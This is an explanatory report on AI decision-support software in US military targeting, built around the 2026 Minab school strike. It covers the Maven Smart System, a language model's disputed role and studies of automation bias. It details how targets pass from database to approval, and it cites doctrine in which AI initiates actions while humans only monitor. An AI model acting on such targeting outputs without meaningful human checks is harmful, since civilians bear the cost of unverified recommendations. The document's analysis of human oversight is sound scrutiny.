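# AI recommendations in military targeting: who decided, when officials will not say what the system recommended

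## Background: AI decision support and the question of who decided

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to help choose what to attack. The software sorts through satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and older intelligence files and proposes targets, and officers decide whether to strike them. When a strike kills civilians, people outside the military ask whether the software proposed the target. In the first days of March 2026, the technology news site Futurism asked the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) that question about a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, where a US missile had killed more than 150 people, most of them children, on 28 February. The Pentagon referred Futurism to US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. Central Command offered nothing further.

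The Washington Post also asked about AI and got no answer. Its story, reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office referred the question to Central Command, which declined to comment because an investigation was pending. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth the same question in writing. They had no official explanation by 24 March, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026).

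Official silence during an open investigation is ordinary and isn't evidence that software picked the school, but this silence continued past the spring. In September, Bloomberg described the findings of the Pentagon's inquiry, citing officials who knew them. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* noted that the Pentagon had not released the full report. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that the US military's main targeting platform had recommended the school site. The best public answer to the question raised in March 2026 therefore comes from unnamed officials, through the press.

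### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An AI decision-support system is software that gathers, sorts or interprets information and proposes options, while a person authorises the action. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divides their functions into describing (flagging relevant information), forecasting (predicting where enemy troops will move, for example) and recommending (nominating a target or a course of action). A system may do one or all of these. The study's examples include an Israeli system, "Where's Daddy?", which reportedly uses mobile phone location data to alert its operators when a person already marked as a target arrives at a given place, and the operators then decide what to do.

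An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, works this way in its "auto-fire" mode.

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it. Blanchard and Bruun point out that when a decision-support system makes the same mistake, nobody is harmed until a person believes the output and acts on it. The case for treating decision support as the less alarming technology therefore depends on that person catching the system's mistakes.

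The line between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons is less firm than the definitions suggest. The Patriot also has a manual mode, in which the operator engages targets, so its classification depends on the mode it is in. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does not consider a decision-support system an autonomous weapon where there is a human decision-maker. That rule is sensible, but it leaves open how much the human has to decide.

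American policy has the same gap. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers only weapon systems, which on its face leaves out planning software that only proposes targets. It does cover semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. Such a weapon may find possible targets and cue them to the operator, provided the operator keeps control over the decision to select. The definition doesn't specify what counts as selecting a target when the weapon has already found the candidates.

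These rules are also changing. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. The English version, NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April without announcing it. The doctrine describes humans initiating actions in current practice, and AI initiating them while humans monitor in future systems. Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

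### Recommendation, approval and the kill chain

In this report, a recommendation is any system output that proposes, ranks or flags a target, or pairs it with a weapon. The definition is deliberately broad. Suppose human analysts put a building on a target list ten years ago, and this year the software moves it to the top and suggests a missile for it. The software has made a recommendation, quite possibly the decisive one, even though it did not discover the building.

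An approval is an authorised person's recorded permission to strike a target. A former senior defence official told the Post that in American practice, staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander approves it. The commander is usually a three-star officer, and sometimes someone higher if the target is sensitive. The procedure is the same whether or not AI generated the target.

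Recommending a target and approving it are both part of what the military calls the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also calls this the "detect-to-engage" sequence and ends it at the attack (CNAS 2021). The longer version suits decision-support systems better, because they also help assess the damage afterwards, and that assessment can put a target back on the list. An autonomous weapon operates only while a mission is being carried out, but a decision-support system can also be used before and after. Its recommendation may therefore come long before the approval, and several people may handle it in between.

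### From Project Maven to the Maven Smart System

The system at the centre of the Minab question began as an aid for analysts who had millions of hours of drone video to watch and could not keep up. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set it up in April 2017 with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). According to an article the department published that year, the immediate aim was to detect 38 classes of objects, chiefly for the fight against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. This was description, in Blanchard and Bruun's terms. The software could label a vehicle, but an analyst still had to work out whose it was and whether it mattered.

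Google, Project Maven's first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The data-analytics company Palantir took over and built the Maven Smart System ("Maven" from here on), a command platform that merges satellite imagery, radar, intercepted signals and other feeds into one picture of the battlefield. The original image-recognition work continued under the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, and usually runs inside the larger platform. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), written with the monitoring group Airwars, reports that Project Maven's first major deployment was in Ukraine in 2022, where results were mixed because snow, dense foliage and decoys hindered it.

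A five-year contract in May 2024 extended Maven to thousands of users at five of the military's combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The contract was worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion. On 9 March 2026, nine days after the Minab strike, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, with a permanent line in the defence budget. Reuters saw the letter containing the order, and Newsmax carried the story in *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). By September, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

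The change in what Maven does matters more for the question of who decided. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the Pentagon joined Maven to Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, in late 2024. (After a dispute over limits on Claude's use, the Pentagon barred Anthropic and turned to its competitors.) Commanders could now have the system list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. A separate feature proposes a weapon for each target. While planners prepared the Iran campaign, the Post reported, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and put them in order of priority. These outputs are all recommendations, and an officer who receives a ranked target with coordinates and a weapon attached mainly has to accept or refuse it, while an analyst who receives a label still has most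 of the thinking to do.

In Gaza, Israel's armed forces used the Gospel, which rapidly produces potential targets, and Lavender, which marks individuals as suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Lavender became widely known in April 2024, when the Israeli magazine +972 published the accounts of six intelligence officers. One source told the magazine that personnel treated Lavender's output "as if it were a human decision".

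### Three questions about one strike

Public argument about such strikes tends to run three questions together:

1. Did the system recommend this target?
2. Did a person authorise the strike?
3. Did that person judge independently of the recommendation?

Officials have mostly answered the question about authorisation. On 11 March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Later that spring Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones (quoted in Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Palantir says people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. In October David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab.

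Suppose a commander approves three strikes in one morning. The first target comes from an old list that analysts drew up by hand, without software. Maven proposed the second, and her staff pulled recent satellite images, checked what the building was used for and concluded that the proposal was right. Maven also proposed the third, which she approved without checking it because it was at the top of the screen and the next one was waiting. A spokesman could truthfully say of each strike that a human made the decision, but his listeners would not learn whether a machine had proposed the target or whether anyone had checked it.

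Cooper's assurance is even less informative about a particular strike, because it describes how the military works in general and doesn't identify anyone. When the Post published its account the same day, it was still unclear who had approved the school as a target.

Defenders of the software can also confuse these questions. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials believed analysts had missed changes at the site and that the compound had probably been on a target list for years. They may well be right about where the error began, but their account doesn't establish whether Maven later ranked the site or matched it with a weapon, or what the approving officer looked at. An outdated human record and an AI recommendation can both be involved in the same strike, because the software works from the records it is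 given.

The House Democrats were more careful. Their letter, as quoted by Common Dreams, asked whether AI had identified the school, and separately whether a human had verified the accuracy of the target. It also asked at what point human review took place. Verification comes close to what independent judgement means here. The officer need not ignore the recommendation, or disagree with it. She needs some basis of her own for accepting it, good enough that she could have caught a bad one and refused it. (Debates about "meaningful human control" over weapons are largely about what that takes.)

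A reasonable objection to all this is that only the authorisation of a strike matters, not what the software suggested. The law of war holds commanders responsible for the strikes they order, whatever tools they used, and a Pentagon official told CNN that responsibility rests with "the human operator and the chain of command".

The legal standard requires more than a signature. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the ICRC wrote that humans must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or carry out are lawful. It is not clear that a person who passes along a machine's output has done this. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that an investigation of the Minab strike would try to establish whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system involved. Nobody can judge that without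 knowing what the output was and what the commander did to check it.

Each answer also requires different evidence. An approval leaves a record with a name on it, at least inside the military. A recommendation leaves a record only if somebody keeps the system's output with the target file, which may not happen. Central Command said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved in a series of strikes in Iraq in 2024, though a senior US official had earlier boasted that AI had helped find the targets. Independent judgement is the hardest to document, because an investigator would have to reconstruct it from what the officer had in front of her, how long she had to look at it, and how often she had rejected recommendations.

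## How a target moves from data to approval

An officer who approves a target sees the end of a process that may have begun years earlier in a different office. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on joint targeting, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), sets out the US rules. The April 2026 revision may have changed some details, but the 2018 steps broadly match the account from the Iran war by Shashank Joshi of The Economist in Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026).

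### Deliberate and dynamic targets

The manual divides targeting into two kinds by timing. In deliberate targeting, staff plan strikes on targets they already know about, such as an air base or a command bunker. In dynamic targeting, they decide to hit unscheduled targets within the current operating period, usually 24 hours. A typical example is a missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel.

The two kinds of targeting overlap. Planners may prepare a strike on a launcher before anyone knows where it will be, then use the faster dynamic procedure to carry out the strike once the launcher appears. A building that has been on a list for years can also become a target of opportunity if priorities change. The Joint Chiefs apply the same general standard of intelligence to both kinds, but accept that staff may know less about a dynamic target at the time of the strike.

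Albergotti reported that the military's AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets, while fixed ones come from lists that the US has compiled over decades. This is a fair account of where fixed targets originate, but it barely covers the role software plays in handling them afterwards. Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* described Maven as central to the process for all targets, between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews.

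### From the database to the map

Suppose that twelve years ago an analyst recorded a warehouse near a harbour as storing naval missiles. This hypothetical case follows the real steps. She entered the warehouse's location and function in the Modernized Integrated Database, which in 2018 was the US military's authoritative store of target intelligence. The database continuously copies itself to hundreds of nodes so that planners everywhere work from the same entry. It also holds the target lists and the no-strike list.

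A few years later the navy sells the warehouse to a food wholesaler. If nobody changes the entry, the copying carries the old label to every planner who looks the building up. (The Minab school had an outdated entry of this kind.)

Satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals keep supplying new data about the harbour, more than any staff could look through. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that computer-vision models make the first pass instead. Engineers train them on labelled pictures, perhaps 10,000 for a single algorithm, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project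 Maven.

When a model finds something that looks like a vehicle or a radar, the user sees a yellow box around it. The box doesn't show what a vehicle is carrying, so trucks in the warehouse yard would get the same box whether they carried missiles or rice. Detections from satellite images reach the whole staff as a live layer on the map, according to an Army account, the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. An analyst can then confirm or correct the label.

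Software could also detect changes to the building. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat* (2026) describes automatic change detection as mature technology, but adds that American agencies still rely mostly on people to analyse imagery. Albergotti's sources said that once a reviewer had noticed an anomaly and flagged the target, computer vision would compare images of it over time.

Maven then brings the sources together on one map. CSIS, citing Manson, counts 179 data sources in Central Command's version in 2024, and the Los Angeles Times reports more than 150. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that before such tools people spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

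Combining data in a single picture can also make one source look like several. Maven might show the old database label next to an intelligence summary whose description of the warehouse came from the same database. The officer would see two sources agreeing, though both relied on the same incorrect database entry.

The Los Angeles Times reported that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, although it is unclear why. Palantir said it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it. After the Minab strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some. Before that, the absence of a warning apparently did not mean that a person or program had checked how old the intelligence was.

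### Nomination, vetting and ranking

When staff think the warehouse may be worth striking, they nominate it for further research and open an electronic target folder, which collects images, notes on the building's function, plans and legal restrictions. Maven can make nomination very quick. At a Palantir conference in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, turned a detection into an entry in the targeting workflow with what he called "left click, right click, left click". According to Flecto's transcript of the talk, *Multi-Domain AI*, the entry lands on a board with columns marked deliberate, dynamic, in execution and complete. Stanley was showing off a product at its maker's conference, so his talk is good evidence of what the software can do but much weaker evidence of how much staff put into a folder in wartime before they move an entry to the next column.

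The next step is target vetting, which is optional under the manual. A commander asks the intelligence agencies to vet a target when it carries a high risk of mischaracterisation or may have both civilian and military uses. The commander can still authorise a strike if the agencies give an unfavourable answer. The Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target because that would overload the agencies. Limiting the checks is sensible, but it directs them at targets that somebody already doubts. Nobody doubts the warehouse, which has a clear, long-standing entry, so it is unlikely to be vetted.

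A validation board then checks that the target serves the commander's objectives and that a strike would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. If the warehouse passes, it goes on the joint target list. A separate no-strike list covers schools, hospitals and other protected places, but only those that someone has added to it.

Commands usually want to strike more targets than they have aircraft and missiles for. They nominate targets from the joint list for a given period, and staff merge the nominations into one draft list in order of priority. Staff can draw a cut line where they expect resources to run out. The Joint Chiefs tell planners to consider how important a target is to the enemy's larger system and how quickly the enemy could restore it. Both judgements depend on the target's function, so a mistake about function affects the ranking. If the warehouse holds food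 but is recorded as a missile store, it will rank high when it shouldn't be on the list.

This part of the work became much faster before the Iran war. In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how they fitted an operation's aims. With Maven, much of that took several minutes, people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the Los Angeles Times. The officer sees a finished order, which she can change. But anyone who wants the warehouse taken off will need a reason, because the Joint Chiefs warn commanders that removing one target may make a whole list ineffective and force planners to find a different set.

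### Weapons, legal advice and approval

Choosing the weapon is called weaponeering. Staff calculate which munition would do the damage they want, and how many, from factors such as the target's size and hardness and the angle at which the weapon arrives. They had automated programs for this by 2018. Maven adds a recommender that ranks the available forces. In Stanley's demonstration, the user could set the criteria, including time to target, fuel and fit of munition. The top match was an armoured vehicle that could strike within 4 minutes and 23 seconds. According to The Decoder's summary, The Guardian reported that the system also weighs stockpiles and a weapon's past performance.

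A weapon recommendation is based on the assumption that the warehouse should be hit. It can also make an error in the file deadlier. If the file wrongly identifies a rice warehouse as a hardened missile store, the system may recommend a heavier weapon.

Trained staff estimate the harm a strike would do to civilians. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the decision goes to the defense secretary or the president. The Joint Chiefs do not allow anyone to decide by numbers alone. But the estimate starts from what the military believes the target to be. Workers inside the warehouse would probably not count as civilians at risk, because the building is listed as a missile store.

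Under the manual, a military lawyer must be immediately available and commanders should consult one at every level. The lawyer considers whether the target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The lawyer usually works from the facts in the folder, and on those facts a missile store beside a naval harbour is an easy case.

The draft list then goes to the commander, who can approve it, reject it or approve it with changes. She normally approves the list as a whole. Staff condense the long target folders into short briefs, and planners explain why they chose the targets. Once a subordinate commander has approved the detailed plan, the overall commander usually hears a summary. On a day with hundreds of targets, her approval could cover a warehouse that nobody mentioned in the briefing. This problem predates AI, since commanders have always worked from summaries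 and a signature never proved that the signer had examined each building on the list.

The military can still catch a mistake after orders go out to ships and squadrons. Albergotti's sources said that people review the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If it becomes apparent that a target is no longer lawful, the military must cancel or suspend the attack. But a reviewer who has a current photograph and no earlier ones will see a warehouse where the file lists one, and may miss changes that earlier photographs would reveal.

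After the strike, Maven can turn damage reports into new target lists within minutes, according to Klare. If a report describes the warehouse as half destroyed, the software may recommend striking it again based on the same false entry.

### When a target appears during operations

A launcher that leaves its tunnel at noon goes through a shorter process with six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Fixing the launcher means confirming what it is and exactly where it is. In the fourth step, "target", staff do most of what they did for the warehouse, but in much less time: they validate the target, check it against legal and other restrictions, choose a weapon, estimate civilian harm and get approval. They may do several of these at once. If one aircraft can both detect the launcher and attack it, the manual allows for a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

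This is closer to Stanley's demonstration, in which, according to the blog Awesome Capital (2026), he narrowed the possible targets to one car in a parking lot. The yellow box matters far more here than it did for the warehouse, because a launcher that nobody has seen before may have no file, only the detection and whatever other sensors can add. If the model has mistaken a water tanker for a launcher, somebody has to notice before the vehicle drives away.

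The best-known figures on the models' accuracy are old and may not reflect current performance. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early testing Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its rate fell to 30% in snow. Military Times gave the same figures in March 2026 as Maven's accuracy on objects in general, but traced them to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report. The figures also omit how often the software marked something harmless as a tank, which matters most to civilians.

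The models' accuracy has depended heavily on where they were used. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, models had trouble with tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Project Maven cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use there.

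In a 2021 Air Force experiment, a targeting system was correct about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence, according to Military Times. The general who described the test blamed the training data. An operator with too many detections to check would naturally start with those that had the lowest confidence scores, and with this system she would have missed most of the errors.

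Newer figures are scarce. CSIS reports that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no error rate. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has set formal criteria for the accuracy, reliability and security of such models, and had accredited two when MeriTalk published *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. Accreditation suggests that someone is testing the models properly, but outsiders still can't tell how often Maven mislabelled objects over Iran.

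### The pace in Iran

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported a total of 5,500 by 11 March. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, Stanley later put the total at 13,000 in 38 days. CSIS calls the first-day figure a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That comparison probably overstates the software's effect a little, since the number of strikes also depends on how many missiles and aircraft are within range.

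The opening pace of a thousand strikes in a day, or one every 86 seconds, was well above the average of about 340 a day over the 38 days. Planners had prepared target lists before the war began, so the 86 seconds doesn't measure how long anyone had to consider each target. The time they had to finalise those lists matters more, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened that too.

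The number of people involved has fallen too. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and about 20 people to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff behind it. The comparison comes from *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's researchers said the ultimate goal was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The exercises are impressive evidence about speed but weaker evidence about care, because a mistaken target in an exercise does not kill anyone.

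Faster software could plausibly make strikes safer. If it takes over the data gathering that Cukor complained about, analysts have more time to think. Stanley argued that people and machines contribute different things and that the right combination would drastically reduce errors.

The effect of faster targeting depends on how commanders use the time they save. They can check the same number of targets more carefully or strike more targets, and in Iran they struck many more. Defense One infers from the Minab strike that targets moved through the process faster than people could validate them. One disaster is weak evidence about more than a thousand other targets, but it is what one would expect if the inference were right.

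### The language model's part

Maven could detect objects and help assess damage before the Pentagon added a language model to it. Claude's role in Iran is disputed. The Washington Post, citing two unnamed people, reported that Maven suggested and ranked hundreds of targets. The report's key sentence, which the blogger Reece (2026) quotes, describes Maven as "powered by Claude". Military Times described Claude itself as ranking targets "semi-autonomously" and drafting legal justifications for the strikes, but it named no source for either claim.

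In Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic agreed that the military was using Claude extensively in Iran but said Claude did not draw up target lists. The source had a reason to play down Claude's part, since people were already asking whether it had helped select the Minab school.

Other accounts also give Claude a smaller role. Defense One, relying on Joshi, describes it as an add-on that helps Maven's other models work together and does not directly recommend targets. Albergotti reported that Claude scans and summarises documents. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that Maven can go through libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action.

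These accounts may conflict less than they seem. The Post's sentence was about Maven, which included Claude as one component. Suppose an officer types a request for every naval missile store on the coast, most important first. A language model could turn her request into a database search, a different algorithm could rank the results, and the language model could then write a paragraph on each of the top twenty. Somebody at Anthropic could truthfully deny that Claude had drawn up the list, even though the officer would feel that she had asked Claude for targets and got them. It isn't public whether Maven divides the work this way.

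Even the smaller role would matter. CSIS reports that Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the geospatial agency, told Manson that language models can absorb thousands of detections, find patterns in them over time and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. It also cites an unnamed official at the agency who said that the models make targeting five times faster, on top of the tenfold gain from computer vision. According to the Post's report, reprinted in The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), most parts of the military used Claude and Maven together daily. Claude may not have been the only such model, since a Pentagon official later swore in court that a version of xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven workflows during the war.

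### Several recommendations and one approval

By the time the commander approves her list, software may have affected the warehouse's place on it several times. It marked the trucks in the yard, returned the building in a search for missile stores, and later ranked it above the cut line and proposed a weapon. Each of those outputs was a recommendation, and different people probably saw them on different days.

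Software also influences the choice of targets by leaving things out. Suppose 3,000 sites match a search and staff have time to look at only the first 1,000. The ranking then excludes the other 2,000 without anyone rejecting them. Or suppose a language model reduces a forty-page folder to a paragraph and drops the sentence about the warehouse's new loading doors. A commander who reads only that paragraph can't take the doors into account when she decides whether to approve the target. Just Security similarly doubts that people who approve only a system's final output have meaningful control if they never look at the data and steps behind it.

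Human staffs have always filtered, ranked and left things out too, and nobody concludes that the captain who typed the list chose the targets. This is a good reason not to say either that Maven "chose" the warehouse just because it appeared on a screen or that Maven had nothing to do with the choice.

The question "did AI pick the target?" can have several true answers. A spokesman could say that a human analyst identified a warehouse twelve years ago, long before the military had Maven, while a planner could say that she would never have looked at the building if Maven hadn't ranked it near the top of her list. To find out what the software contributed, an investigator would have to ask about particular steps, such as which search returned the building and how high it ranked.

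## How people treat a machine's recommendation

Even if an investigator recovered everything Maven displayed about a target, she wouldn't know whether the approving officer had checked the file and found that the software was right or had just assumed it was. Psychologists have studied this difference for decades, mostly outside the military, and have recently begun to run experiments with soldiers.

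### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). The Central Command staff who expected Maven to flag stale intelligence risked errors of omission, because they had less reason to check the date on a file if no flag appeared.

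The opposite tendency, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the evidence shows that the machine is more reliable.

Relying too heavily on a machine's output and wrongly rejecting it can both be deadly. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which failures of the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification contributed to three deaths. The crews' organisation habitually relied on the automated settings. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

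An officer can agree with a machine most of the time without being biased towards it. If a system is right 95 times in 100 and she accepts 95 of its recommendations, she may have caught every mistake, or she may have rejected five correct recommendations and accepted five wrong ones. Her override rate (the share of recommendations she rejects) is 5% in both cases. Researchers can tell these cases apart in an experiment because they know the right answers.

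### Experiments with civilians

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents practised telling their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by features such as wing shape. They then had 10 or 7 seconds in each of ten rounds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. After most answers they received a second opinion, which the researchers attributed either to an AI algorithm or to a human analyst, and described either as extensively tested or as still in testing. The researchers randomised whether the opinion was correct. Respondents could then change their answer.

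Respondents changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice. That figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, so it understates how often they switched when the adviser disagreed. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of switching. The chance rose to 25% among people who knew a little and fell to 16% among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a slight grasp of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

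Self-confidence also affected how often respondents switched their answers after AI advice. Those who had got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got none right. These percentages measure reliance, not error, because a switch can correct a mistake as well as cause one.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a robot's advice was random by design. The researchers first reminded participants that a mistake could kill children. Participants then saw eight images in succession, each for about two-thirds of a second and each with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image came back without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. The robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered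 again and decided whether to fire a missile.

In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their answer in 58% of cases when a robot contradicted them. In an online experiment with 423 people, they did so in 67% of cases. Their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. The robot's appearance made little difference. Some online participants interacted with an animated humanoid. Others read the verdict in a text box, the version closest to targeting software, and still reversed their answer in 65% of disagreements.

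"Overtrust" is a slightly harsh word for this. Participants rated their initial confidence at about 55 out of 100, and those in the online experiment thought the robot was better at the task than they were. Someone who is close to guessing should listen to a better-informed adviser. The participants' mistake was to believe, with little basis, that the robot was better informed. It had introduced itself as fallible, and nobody told them how earlier rounds had turned out. An officer who approves strikes may be in much the same position, because it can take her weeks to learn who was in a building, if she ever does.

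Participants were more reluctant to change their judgement when they had identified the target as civilian than when they had identified it as an enemy. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures, and they call for tests on people with relevant expertise.

### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Those are shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjustment for factors such as age and practice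 scores.

Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One that the result suggests training against automation bias could work. It might, but other differences between the cadets and the civilians could also explain the result. The cadets took the test three years later, when AI tools were far more common, and people who choose a military academy differ from other students in many ways. To show that training caused the difference, researchers would have to train some cadets and not others.

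Kahn and colleagues measured algorithm aversion as failing to switch answers when the AI was right, and found nearly the same rate among cadets (44%) and civilians (45%). These rates probably exaggerate distrust of the AI, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and kept it. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, one would expect about 519 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516.

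The largest military experiment also found no evidence of automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy civilian harm. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information, Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026).

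This finding seriously challenges the assumption of many legal scholars that soldiers will defer to machines. But it concerns relative trust, and soldiers who trust software less than they trust a colleague may still fail to check either. A reader of Schneier's blog wondered whether the participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. Experiments also can't easily reproduce the pressure from a commander who wants a hundred more targets by evening. Shereshevsky himself asks readers to treat a single study with caution.

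The effect of extra detail is also ambiguous. It is encouraging if the detail let soldiers verify the recommendation, but less so if it only reassured them. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow made misplaced trust more likely.

Most experiments last minutes, but staff may use a targeting system for years. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 US cadets work with an adviser for three months. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced a wartime dilemma with five options that traded soldiers' lives against civilians'. After they chose, the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. Thirty cadets changed their answer, 49% of those advised by the robot and 48% of those advised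 by a person. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

No group answered a second time without advice, so a few cadets might have changed their minds anyway. But the results suggest that after trainees have worked with a machine for months, it can sway them about as much as a person can, even on how many civilians may die.

### What makes people check less

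Checking takes time and attention, so people do less of it when they are short of either. Horowitz and Kahn's respondents switched their answers more often in the harder rounds. In Holbrook and colleagues' laboratory experiment, initial confidence was 49 out of 100 among participants who deferred to the robot and 66 among those who kept their own answers. People therefore rely on a machine most in difficult cases, where they are least able to tell whether it is wrong.

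Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more errors of automation bias with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who has approved 999 sound recommendations is unlikely to check the next one carefully. The experiments with aircraft and drone images may understate the complacency that builds up over months with a system that is usually right, because the advice in them was random and participants had only ten or twelve rounds to get used to it.

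Experience can protect people from a machine's mistakes, as the curve for AI knowledge suggests, but it can also lead them to adopt those mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants who had worked with a biased AI on a classification task kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. An intelligence analyst who forms her own view before seeing a system's recommendation may therefore still repeat errors she picked up from using the system earlier.

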